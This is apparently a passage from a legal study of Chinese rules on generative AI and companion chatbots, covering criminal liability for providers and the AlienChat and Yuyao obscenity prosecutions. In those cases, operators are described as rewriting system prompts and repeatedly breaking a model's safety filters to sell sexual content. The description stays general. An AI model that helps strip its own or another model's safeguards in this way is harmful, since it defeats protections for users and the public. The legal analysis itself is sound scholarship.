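The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an English translation. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that only develops a model or uses one internally. Article 22 includes services offered through a programming interface, so in the letter-writing example the measures probably cover both the model provider and the app operator. It is again doubtful whether they cover a company that only publishes weights.

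Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". An ordinary platform is responsible for how it manages what its users post, whereas a chatbot company is responsible under Article 9 for the chatbot's output as if its own staff had written it. The company cannot excuse the output simply by saying that a user asked for it. But Article 9 includes the phrase "in accordance with law" and lists no consequences, so what a producer's responsibility involves depends on other laws.

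Article 4 bans a broad range of material: incitement to subversion, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false and harmful information, and content that harms the nation's image.

Article 14 contains the duties that matter most in practice. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the regulator. If the provider discovers that a user is breaking the law with the service, it must warn the user, limit the account's functions, or suspend or close the account. It must also keep the records and report the user. An app operator that found out about the fake flat would therefore have to keep the records and report the user even if it had already closed the account.

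The duty to retrain has no real equivalent for older platforms. A web host can comply by deleting a file, but a model that has produced a banned text can produce it again. The duty to retrain is also the hardest to enforce, because no training run guarantees that the model will never repeat the text, and a small app operator cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

Both parts of Article 14 apply only once the provider "discovers" something. The measures require a complaints channel, which helps providers discover problems, but Article 14 does not require them to search their users' conversations, and Article 11 forbids them from illegally keeping inputs and usage records that can identify users. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January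 2023, require labels on generated images and video.

### Companion chatbots

The rules for companion chatbots go further. Five agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or teaching tools.

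Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, encourage self-harm, or emotionally manipulate users into making harmful decisions. They must display pop-up reminders that the replies come from AI if a user shows signs of dependence, and a separate reminder of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. A provider that detects a risk to a user's life must step in and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. To detect dependence or a risk to life, a provider has to judge a user's state of mind from conversations that may contain nothing illegal, which goes well beyond deleting illegal text.

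A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the provider has done this.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, pays 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about 29,000 dollars) if the breach endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. Chinese law limits the fines a ministry can create on its own, but other statutes may allow heavier fines for the same conduct.

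Large companies still reacted quickly. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their main chatbots on the day the rules took effect, and that Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. The cost of compliance and the regulator's power to shut down a service are likelier reasons than a fine of 200,000 yuan, which is small for companies of their size.

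### The gap between the rules and the crime

Neither set of measures ranks high enough for the refusal offence. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, describes the AI rules as departmental rules and lower-ranking documents under three general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A January 2026 commentary from the firm notes that China has no statute dedicated to AI, so the companion rules had to rely on other laws.

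A prosecutor could try to use that dependence to argue that the measures only spell out what the higher laws already require, so a breach of the measures is also a breach of those laws. The 2023 measures open by citing the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes as their basis. The companion measures do the same and add a State Council regulation on protecting minors online, as the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) shows.

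The argument holds only where the higher law itself contains the duty. Ministries routinely cite a parent statute when they make rules, so if the citation were enough, nearly every departmental rule would count, and the phrase "laws and administrative regulations" in Article 286-1 would exclude almost nothing.

Article 21 of the 2023 measures creates no new criminal offence and directs regulators to penalise providers under existing statutes. Where those statutes provide no penalty, regulators may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction by a deadline, and may suspend the service if it refuses. The article also refers to criminal responsibility "where a crime is constituted", but the Criminal Law determines when that is the case.

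The rank of the AI rules matters only for the refusal offence. A provider that clearly knows of a customer's fraud and keeps helping can commit the assistance offence whatever the rules' rank.

### What the Cybersecurity Law can supply

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the obvious place to look for a higher duty. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes a 14-article amendment that raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI.

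Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers AI, is no use to a prosecutor because it puts no duty on any company. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Huanqiu's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025) reports that Wang Xiang, the spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, described the article before its adoption as a provision of principle.

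The older, general duties are more useful. They bind "network operators", which include anyone who provides services over a network, so they cover chatbot companies. Article 49 comes closest to the content duty in the 2023 measures. It requires operators to manage the information their users publish. If operators discover information that a statute or administrative regulation bans from being published or transmitted, they must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report it.

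The first part of Article 49 fits chatbots badly, because the user did not write the reply and usually nobody else sees it. The second part is wider if a court reads it alone, since the service certainly transmits the reply. Article 52 supports that reading, because it requires regulators to demand the same steps for any banned information they find and does not mention users. A Chinese court would probably accept this reading, although a strict reader of criminal statutes could object that all of Article 49 is about users' posts.

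Other articles apply less clearly to AI services. Article 50 requires messaging and download services to cut off users they know are sending malicious programs or banned information, and a chatbot is not obviously either kind of service. Article 24 requires providers to fix "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in their products. A regulator might argue that a model that writes malware on request poses such a risk, but the phrase more naturally describes a flaw that lets attackers in.

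Article 11 imposes the broadest duty. It requires anyone who provides services through networks to take necessary measures to prevent illegal and criminal activity online. That could cover almost any misuse of a model, so no company could work out from it what its chatbot must refuse. Article 11 would therefore be a poor basis for a conviction, and Cheng's complaint about broad regulatory duties in criminal trials applies to it in full.

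The 2024 Network Data Security Regulation also ranks high enough, because the State Council issued it. *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (Sabio, 2024) reproduces it in English. Article 19 requires generative AI providers to strengthen the security of their training data and deal with data security risks, but it does not mention what the model produces. Article 9 adds a general duty to protect data and to prevent crimes that target or use it.

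The duties in the AI measures therefore have very uneven support in higher law:

| Duty in the AI measures | Higher-ranking source | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, delete and report illegal output | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 49 and 52 | Fairly good |
| Secure training data | Data regulation, Article 19 | Good |
| Act against users who break the law | Cybersecurity Law, Article 50 | Doubtful for chatbots |
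| Retrain the model | None specific | Poor |
| Label generated content | Cybersecurity Law, Article 11, through mandatory national standards | Indirect |
| Step in when a companion user is in danger | None specific | Poor |

The State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services also requires services to stop the spread of illegal content, which slightly strengthens the first row.

The easiest refusal case to bring against an AI company may be one over leaked user data rather than misuse. Articles 42 to 44 of the Cybersecurity Law require operators to protect users' information. If a chatbot company ignores a regulator's order to secure its stored conversations and they leak, it has breached a statutory duty, with a consequence listed in Article 286-1. The lowest threshold is 500 items of sensitive data. A lawyer might dispute whether a conversation with a machine counts as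 a "communication", but users also type in financial details that may be sensitive data, such as their debts and bank balances.

### From discovery to prosecution

In the letter-writing example, suppose a tenant who has lost a deposit sends one of the messages about the flat to the firm that runs the app, and the firm discovers the misuse. It closes the account that produced the message, but it keeps no records, reports nothing and leaves the app unchanged. Other customers go on producing similar letters. The firm has already broken Article 14 of the 2023 measures, but it has not committed the refusal offence, because no regulator has ordered it to do anything.

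More tenants complain, and the local internet regulator sends the firm a written order with two demands and a two-week deadline. The firm must stop the app from sending letters based on forty listed fake adverts and delete the stored copies. It must also have the model corrected so that it no longer writes such letters. The firm ignores both demands.

Article 48 of the Cybersecurity Law bans the use of networks to publish information relating to fraud, and Articles 49 and 52 require operators to stop transmitting banned information. If an operator fails to do so, regulators must order a correction and issue a warning under Article 69, and may also fine the firm 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the firm refuses to make the correction, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. Regulators can then also suspend the business, close the app or revoke its licence, and they must fine the people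 directly responsible 50,000 to 200,000 yuan each.

If the effects are exceptionally severe, the company pays 2 million to 10 million yuan (up to about 1.5 million dollars) and the individuals pay 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The new maximum is twenty times the old cap, though a letter-writing app is unlikely to cause enough damage to reach it.

A prosecutor could then charge the refusal offence if the firm's refusal leads to illegal information spreading on a large scale. The usual threshold is 2,000 items, and an app with a few dozen dishonest customers could produce that many letters in a week. But each letter goes first to the one customer who asked for it. The thresholds date from 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, and it is hard to say whether 2,000 private replies count as large-scale spreading. The founder may be in more danger from the assistance offence, because a court can infer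 knowledge from signs such as a regulator's notice.

The second demand, to correct the model, comes from Article 14 of the 2023 measures and has no clear basis in any statute. The regulator can suspend the service if the firm refuses, but a court that reads Article 286-1 strictly should not convict anyone for that refusal. The firm could also argue that it could not comply because it does not own the model, and the 2019 Interpretation requires courts to consider that. Both protections depend on the judge separating the two demands, but Cheng thinks courts tend to treat the whole order as the source of the duty.

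Regulators seldom need to resort to prosecution. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over vulgar content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reports. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a national clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information. Compared with enforcement on this scale, prosecutions for refusing an order would be rare even if every AI duty were in a statute.

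### The draft cybercrime law

Three drafts published in 2026 would move AI duties into higher-ranking law. The police ministry's draft law on preventing cybercrime, with 68 articles, would do the most. The ministry published it on 31 January and took comments until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). It is still some way from adoption. In February, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) listed it as "planned", with no date for a vote, and the State Council had yet to submit it to the legislature. It had been a backup item on each of the legislature's annual plans from 2021 to 2025.

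In the text that NPC Observer hosts, Article 40 would require providers of generative AI to monitor for, prevent, block and deal with the use of their services to make and spread rumours and other illegal information, or to insult and defame people. Article 42 would require AI providers to do the same for any illegal or criminal activity by their users and for abnormal behaviour such as generating malicious code in bulk, and then to keep records and report to the police. Article 41 would require online services and makers of phones and similar devices to look for unlabelled AI content and either remove or label it.

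This would change what the duty requires as well as its legal rank. The 2023 measures set out what a provider must do when it discovers misuse, while the draft would require it to look for misuse. A regulator could then cite a statute when ordering the firm behind the letter-writing app to build a filter for fraudulent letters. Article 5 softens this by tying each company's duties to its type of service, size and abilities, so a two-person firm could not be held to the standard of a national chatbot company.

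Article 60 of the draft sets fines of up to 5 million yuan for companies that neglect these duties, half the new maximum in the Cybersecurity Law. Article 66 adds the usual reference to criminal liability. If the legislature passes the draft in this form, the refusal offence could cover most misuse of AI models, provided its other conditions are met. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) opposes the bill as a serious threat to human rights.

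Article 19 of the draft would also ban knowingly helping others break the law online. It resembles the assistance offence, but it adds cloud computing and the rental of computing power to the listed kinds of help, and it also covers help with acts that are illegal but not criminal. The penalties are administrative, so a company could be fined even where no court could convict it.

### The draft law on cyberviolence

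The Cyberspace Administration published a 60-article draft law against online abuse on 29 July 2026 and took comments until 28 August. CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026) notes that the draft builds on a departmental rule in force since August 2024. The authorities are therefore already turning a departmental rule into a statute in this field, and doing the same with the rules on AI would close the gap for AI generally.

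The draft law's AI duties are narrow and do not cover fraud or malware. According to lawyers at the firm JunHe, writing in Conventus Law (2026), Article 13 would require providers to strengthen their safeguards against the use of AI to create or spread abusive content, and to label generated content under the existing rules. Companies could be fined up to 10 million yuan for the worst violations. If the draft is enacted, the refusal offence could apply to a provider that ignores an order about AI-made abuse, such as a service that keeps producing humiliating fake pictures of a named person.

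Article 54 would make a provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was abusing someone through its service and did not act. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which can support a claim for damages but is not enough for either of the two special offences.

### The overhaul of the internet information rules

On 3 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration also published a new draft revision of the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services. According to the official notice, the drafters had revised the text after the Cybersecurity Law changed. This second public consultation closed on 2 August. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the regulation would grow from 27 articles to 94 and take in duties now spread across dozens of sector rules, including those on generative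 AI and recommendation algorithms.

The regulator's summary, carried by the business news outlet Yicai, describes a separate part of the draft on "intelligent information services". This part would require labels on generated content, forbid providers from forcing AI services on users, ban the use of algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision, and strengthen the response to larger AI safety risks. Elsewhere, the draft would bar people from helping others break the law.

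This draft would close the gap if the State Council issues the final text, as it did in 2000. That seems likely, since MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the revision is on the State Council's own legislative agenda for the year. If the Cyberspace Administration issued the text alone, it would be another departmental rule. An administrative regulation needs no vote in the legislature, so the revision could give AI duties the necessary rank sooner than the cybercrime law.

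How much criminal law could then enforce depends on the final wording. A duty to label generated images is precise enough for a criminal court, which can check whether a company applied the label. A duty to respond to "larger safety risks" would give a judge little more guidance than Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law does now. In its agenda, the State Council also calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, which would be the natural place to define such risks.

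## Chinese prosecutions of people who ran AI chat services

Prosecutors have already brought cases without waiting for these drafts. In two cases that the Chinese press reported in detail, courts sent people who ran AI chat services to prison for producing obscene material for profit, a crime that requires neither a correction order nor a statute on AI. In both cases, the defendants had built their service on a general-purpose model and disabled its limits on sexual content. Nobody who had trained a model stood trial with them.

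### AlienChat

AlienChat was a companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support through chats with AI characters. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) summarises the first judgment. The developers started work in May 2023. They connected the app to language models from abroad and changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to override the models' limits on sexual content. They launched the app in June and promoted it with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for authors. By the arrests in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about 520,000 dollars) in fees.

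The police acted after users reported the app. They randomly sampled 150 paying users, and police examiners classed 3,618 (29%) of the 12,495 segments in those users' conversations as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene segment. The sample left out the four fifths of users who never paid, so the figures can't be applied to the whole service. Among paying users, though, sexual chat was clearly a normal use of the app. The other 71% of segments give some support to the developers' claim that they were selling companionship.

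In September 2025 a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted two people of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months. Beijing News calls them by the pseudonyms Wang and Li.

According to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, the court held that the model would not have gone on producing obscene content if the developers had not repeatedly changed the system prompt. It also found that they made the changes to help sexual conversations run smoothly, not to improve the app's performance. The court faulted them for failing to assess the app's security, file the app with the regulator, or check whether its output was lawful. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the developers did review the characters' background stories, but not what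 users typed or what the model replied.

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, told the court that the changes were meant to make the characters livelier and more responsive to users' emotional needs. Zhou also pointed out that the app was already running when the government issued its measures on generative AI in July 2023. This argument is weak because the app kept operating for about eight months while the measures were in force.

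Zhou had a better argument on causation. Zhou told the South China Morning Post, in *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), that the foreign models of the time were prone to sexual replies anyway, as technical experts had testified. If so, the prompt may have mattered less than the court thought. Zhou asked for an experiment to test whether the same instructions would necessarily lead to obscene text. This was a sensible request, since anyone with access to the same models could run the app with and without the prompt changes and count the obscene replies. However, the same models may no longer have been available, because suppliers often replace them.

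The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned to consider whether authoritative experts should explain the technology. It held a second hearing on 21 May and ruled on 3 December. Beijing News' *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026) reported that the court changed the conviction to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit and left both prison terms unchanged. Beijing News learned this from the defendants' families, and the Yangtse Evening Post heard it from Zhou. Neither newspaper gave the court's reasons or mentioned whether anyone had run the experiment.

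The unchanged prison terms are weak evidence of how seriously the court took the added words, because a Chinese appeal court may correct the name of the crime but may not increase the sentence if only the defendants appealed.

### How the charge kept changing

The police, the prosecutors and two courts had trouble deciding what the crime was. Beijing News listed the charge at each stage:

| Stage | Charge |
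|---|---|
| Police open a case on the app | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of information networks |
| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors indict | Disseminating |
| First judgment | Producing |
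| Appeal ruling | Producing and disseminating |

Neither the refusal offence nor the assistance offence is on the list, and neither would have fitted. The refusal offence requires a correction order, and Zhou complained that the authorities should have tried warnings or a demand to fix the app before turning to criminal law. The assistance offence requires a crime by someone else. A customer who asks a chatbot for a sexual story and reads it alone has not sold or spread anything, and no users faced charges. City News Service's *'Sending Indecent Photos to Friends Illegal' Rumor Clarified* describes private intimate content between individuals, such as couples, as generally a moral matter and not a legal one. Because the users had committed no crime that the developers could have assisted, prosecutors could convict the developers only by treating them as the offenders themselves.

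Press coverage mentions no action against the companies that supplied the foreign models. In arguing about causation, Zhou put part of the blame on them, but they were outside China, and the court's findings concerned what the developers had done to the models.

### Yuyao

The defendants in the second case were less sympathetic. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利* (2026) describes how Zheng, formerly a core AI programmer at a large Chinese game company, came across a foreign sex chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build one for money. Zheng assembled a team of six that included a colleague and people Zheng had met online. They bypassed the safety limits of an existing model and launched the service on a platform outside China in January 2025. Customers paid to exchange sexual messages with a character they picked, and could then spend points on pictures.

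Police opened a case in July 2025 and had arrested all six by September. The service had produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, and had taken in 24,000 dollars (about 170,000 yuan). Examiners reviewed all the animated images and a random sample of 12,500 stills, and classed more than 5,000 of the animations and more than 9,000 of the sampled stills as obscene.

The court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit. It fined them and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed. The sentences were public by 8 September 2026, the date of the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

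Zheng set out to copy a pornographic product, so intent was easy to establish. The dispute was over whether the team had "produced" anything.

### Who produces a chatbot's reply

Several parties contribute to a chatbot's obscene reply. The user asks for it, the app operator writes the standing instructions, and the model provider trained the model. AlienChat also rewarded character authors, so a character's creator might be neither the user nor the operator. The crime of producing obscene material dates from a time when it was usually clear who had written the book or shot the film.

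Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, thinks the operators are not producers of pornography. The South China Morning Post quotes Yan as arguing that developers only supply a tool and at most "help users" to generate it, and that punishing helpers is questionable when the users face no charge. This is a serious objection because Chinese law normally requires a principal offender before anyone can be an accomplice. If the operators are only helpers and the users committed no crime, the operators should not be guilty either.

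Both courts avoided the problem by finding that the operators were principals. In the AlienChat case, the first court held that the developers played a decisive role in producing the content because they trained the AI to produce it. It also cited the 2023 measures, under which a provider bears the responsibility of a content producer.

The second ground is much weaker than the first. Article 9 of the measures does not define a crime, and the measures rank too low to support even the refusal offence. It would be odd if the same rule determined who is a "producer" for a crime with far heavier penalties. Article 9 also covers every provider, including a careful one whose chatbot is tricked once into writing something obscene. The finding about the developers' own changes is enough for the conviction without the second ground.

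The Yuyao court based its reasoning on the defendants' control over what the AI produced. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, told Legal Daily that producing obscene material means expressing particular ideas or feelings in it through conception, design or arrangement. Zhu said that models usually come with safety filters and are not criminal tools in themselves, but that these defendants kept testing and breaking the filters until they had turned a general-purpose tool into one for making pornography. The defendants argued that customers chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built in advance, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output and directly caused it through their conduct.

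Zhu's definition does not fit the facts perfectly, since a customer who describes a picture in detail has arguably done more of the conceiving than Zheng. The framework argument, on its own, also covers too many cases, because the users of every chatbot, and even of a word processor, act inside a framework that somebody else built. Zheng's team differs from other providers because it removed the safety limits in order to sell what they had blocked. An operator who leaves the limits in place has not done this, even if a customer finds a way around them.

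Under this reading, most ordinary AI companies would not count as producers. It is also consistent with Cheng's test for platforms, which depends on whether the same harm would have happened about as often without the operator's own arrangements. The first AlienChat court made a finding on that point, and Zhou's proposed experiment would have tested it.

Cases would remain difficult if the operator chose a model that never had limits, perhaps one whose weights anybody can download, and changed nothing. There would be no safety mechanism to break, so the most persuasive part of the Yuyao reasoning would not apply. A court could still point to how the operator advertised the service or to the characters it offered. If Zhou was right about the foreign models of 2023, AlienChat was partly such a case.

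Officials have not kept strictly to the narrow reading either. Chen Jing, who heads a criminal division at the intermediate court in Ningbo, the larger city that administers Yuyao, commented that AI providers must "actively" carry out their duty to manage content safety. Failing to do so is negligence or a breach of an administrative rule, which is very different from making pornography. The first AlienChat judgment also mixed the two when it listed the missing filing and the lack of output checks alongside the changes to the prompt. Judges had likewise failed to separate the two clearly in the Qvod case, where the operator's defence was technical neutrality.

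Tolerating misuse would be a separate basis for conviction. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes a study which found that under German law, too, prosecutors can pursue tech companies that tolerate the use of their AI for child abuse images. This liability depends on what the company knew and failed to stop, and doesn't require treating the company as the creator of the images.

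The producer argument would also be hard to extend to other kinds of misuse. Producing obscene material for profit is a crime defined by the material's content, and it is complete once the material exists, whereas fraud requires somebody to deceive a victim. If the letter-writing app's founder removed a model's limits on fraudulent letters, the founder would have produced the letters in the Yuyao sense, but the customer would be the one committing the fraud. The founder's guilt would depend on helping with it, which raises questions about what the founder knew that hardly arose in the two obscenity cases.

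### Private chats

The theory behind the Criminal Law is that obscene material harms social order because it circulates. Zhou argued that AlienChat's conversations did not circulate, and that it was hard to see whom they had harmed, since they were one-to-one, the users had steered them and nobody shared them publicly.

The first court partly agreed. According to Zhang, it accepted that the content lacked the features of dissemination, which helps explain why it convicted the developers of producing the material rather than disseminating it, as prosecutors had charged. But it still found serious social harm and noted that the amount of material, the number of members and the income were all far above the thresholds for the crime.

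Two commentators quoted by Cao defended that result. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, argued that the chats may be private but the models and platforms behind them are public, and that unchecked content can hurt users, especially minors. Zhu Wei, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks private sexual talk stops being a private matter when an uncontrolled platform amplifies it for profit. Xu's point about minors would be strong if there were evidence that many users were children, but the reported findings include none. Zhu's point is better because the service is sold publicly even when each conversation is private. Selling obscene books one at a time to adults who read them at home is also a crime in China.

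The appeal court went further than the first judgment by adding dissemination. Its ruling may rest on the operator's service delivering each reply to a paying customer, or on the rankings and rewards, which spread popular characters from one user to others. The basis will remain unclear until the court's reasons are public. It matters for other services because every chatbot delivers replies, but only some apps use rankings.

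Chinese courts already treat private messaging as a possible means of dissemination. Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, reported that a defendant surnamed Lu was convicted for forwarding 54 obscene clips to WeChat contacts, without making any money. But Lu sent existing clips to several people, while a chatbot writes new text for the one person who asked. If the Shanghai court did mean that delivering such a reply is dissemination, a prosecutor in a refusal case could also use the ruling to argue that thousands of private replies amount to the large-scale spread of illegal information.

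The Yuyao court, by contrast, convicted Zheng's team only of producing. Its judge treated the difference between public and closed settings as important to the length of the sentence but not to guilt.

### Counting what a machine makes

Sentences for obscenity depend heavily on quantity. Under a 2004 judicial interpretation, producing or spreading at least 200 obscene pictures or texts online for profit is a crime. At 1,000 the crime is considered serious and carries three to ten years in prison, and at 5,000 it is considered especially serious and carries at least ten years. A separate scale for fees starts at 10,000 yuan.

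Applied literally, these scales would have meant very heavy sentences for all the defendants. The Yuyao sample alone contained more than 9,000 obscene stills, and the top band starts at 5,000. AlienChat's fees were more than fourteen times the 250,000 yuan at which the top band for income starts. If the sampled users were typical, AlienChat's paying customers had about 580,000 obscene segments between them.

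Yet the Yuyao court found the circumstances only "serious" and gave terms near the bottom of that band, and no AlienChat defendant got more than four years. Zhu Zhanglin's explanation was that courts should reasonably discount quantities inflated by AI, which can produce pictures in bulk at the press of a button. They should also consider how far the material spread, the risk of further spread and the actual harm, and should distinguish bulk generation from generation on demand, and public distribution from closed exchanges. Zhu still wanted strict punishment for people who generate material on a massive scale and spread it widely.

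This is a good answer to the objection that counts mean little when output is automatic. A customer who dislikes a picture can generate twenty more in a minute, whereas a film collector in 2004 had to obtain each file. The number of obscene "segments" in a chat also depends on how an examiner divides the conversation.

The discount makes sentences harder to predict because Zhu gave no figure for it, and the two cases do not suggest a formula either. AlienChat took in about 21 times as much money as Zheng's service, yet its main defendant's sentence was only two months longer than the longest in the Yuyao case. The gap might be so small because Zheng planned a pornographic service from the start and it produced pictures, while AlienChat sold text and had other uses. Income is probably the fairer starting point of the two, since customers decide each time whether to pay, though some of AlienChat's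 3.63 million yuan came from people who never had an obscene conversation.

### Other cases

When the AlienChat appeal opened, an analyst told the South China Morning Post that legal databases held no precedent involving AI and pornographic content. There was at least one earlier conviction, though it did not involve running a service. KOCPC's *China’s first case of using AI to write pornographic novels for profit* (2025) reports that a court in Hubei province sentenced a man surnamed Ke to ten months. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Ke used AI tools to write dozens of obscene novels, published them on pornographic sites outside China and sold them on a different website for 15 to 30 yuan each, earning about 20,000 yuan. According to the same outlet's Chinese report, the court also fined him 5,000 yuan.

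Ke was the user of the writing tools, and the court readily called Ke the producer. Ke chose to make the novels, put them up for sale and kept the money. The three judgments are consistent if the producer is whoever sets up the making of obscene material and sells it, whatever software does the writing. On that view, neither AlienChat's customers, who only bought the result, nor the suppliers of Ke's writing tools, who sold a general tool, were producers.

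OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) records Chinese convictions of people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography, but does not name the charge. These sales would fit the assistance offence, because a buyer who goes on to sell obscene material commits a crime that the seller has helped with, and one of the listed signs that a seller knew about the crime is that the tool was made specially for breaking the law. No conviction of an AI operator under either special offence has come to light.

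The Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. Yicai's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) describes it as mainly about private disputes, over matters such as deepfakes, personal data, algorithmic pricing and accidents with self-driving cars. A Beijing Youth Daily commentary that supported the Yuyao verdict also quotes the guidance as promising severe punishment for those who use deepfakes and similar technology to make, sell or spread obscene material. That promise covers people like Ke and Zheng, but it does not help a court decide whether a chatbot's operator is the one who made the material.

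## Whether the two offences fit a company that supplies a model

The AlienChat developers and Zheng's team took someone else's model and removed its limits to sell what the limits had blocked. A company that trains a model and leaves the limits in place is much harder to treat as the producer of a user's scam letter. Prosecutors who wanted to charge such a company would probably try the refusal offence or the assistance offence, and how well either fits depends heavily on how the company supplies its model.

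A hosted chatbot is a finished service with user accounts, run on the company's own computers. A company can also offer a programming interface, which lets other firms' software send text to those computers and receive replies. The company then deals with the firms that run the apps and rarely with the people who use them. Some companies publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. One company may supply the same model in all three ways.

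### The supplier's legal status

A company that offers a hosted chatbot or a programming interface fits the 2019 Interpretation's definition of a network service provider, because the chatbot is an application service and the interface is a computing service.

Scholars of private law reach much the same result with more difficulty. Xiong Qi's copyright article *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025) argues that generative AI platforms are still network service providers, although Chinese rules do not separate supplying content from supplying a service. Xiong would have courts apply the rules for storage services by analogy. The tort law article *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* prefers the label "new type of network service provider", because these companies run a neutral technology but also help make the content. A criminal court would not need an analogy to cover a chatbot or an interface, and Article 3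 of the Criminal Law would forbid one.

A company that publishes downloadable weights is a provider for its download page, so a regulator can order it to take the page down. But once someone runs a copy on their own computer, the company gives them no access, computing, storage or transmission. The better reading is that its status as a provider does not extend past the download. A site where other people upload their own models is in much the same position as an app store.

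Han Kun notes that the departmental rules on synthetic media bind "technical supporters" as well as public-facing services, and that both must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion. These rules cover many companies that supply the model behind an app, but breaching a departmental rule cannot by itself support the refusal offence.

### What an order could demand

A regulator who finds a model writing scam letters could make four obvious demands, and suppliers differ sharply in how far they can comply.

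| Demand | Hosted chatbot | Programming interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a customer | Easy, though the person can register again | Easy for an app operator, at the expense of its honest users | Impossible after download |
| Filter the output | Possible, but some banned text gets through | Possible, with less context | Only in new copies, and users can remove the filter |
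| Retrain the model | Possible, slow, uncertain result | The same, and customers' apps may stop working properly | Only as a new version |
| Recall the model | Possible | Possible | Download page only |

An order to cut off a customer suits a criminal court best, because the company either closed the account by the deadline or did not, much as Hu either switched off the proxy servers or went on selling. But when a company supplies its model through a programming interface, its customer is the app operator. The model provider behind the letter-writing app may be unable to tell the dishonest landlord's requests from anyone else's, so it can only drop the whole firm or press it to close the landlord's account. Only the firm can precisely carry out an order to stop the landlord, so the ability test in the 2019 Interpretation should defeat a charge against the model provider. An order to stop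 serving the firm would pass the test, but it might be disproportionate if the firm has thousands of honest users.

A filter is a separate program that reads requests and replies and blocks some of them. A regulator can check that a company has installed one and tested it on forty listed letters. No company can guarantee that its model will never write a fraudulent letter, because whether a letter is fraudulent often depends on facts outside the text. For example, "The flat is still free, and I can hold it if you pay the deposit today" can be honest or fraudulent, depending on whether the flat exists. A company can therefore obey an order to take specific steps, but not one that requires its model never to write a fraudulent letter.

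Retraining is harder to judge. Xiong suggests that a court can require a company to change the model's parameters when a particular prompt reliably brings back the infringing content. This limit is also useful in criminal cases because the regulator would have to name the prompt, and the company could run it before and after the change. Xu Wei (2024), writing on civil liability in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, would let people give notice with chat records and screenshots. The provider would then have to prevent the harmful content from reappearing for a certain period, within limits set by its business model and the state of the technology.

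Criminal courts have no good reason to be stricter than that. The time limit would also have helped in the Yuante case, where the court relied on orders one and two years old. Models change constantly, so an order about a two-year-old version may describe a fault that nobody can reproduce.

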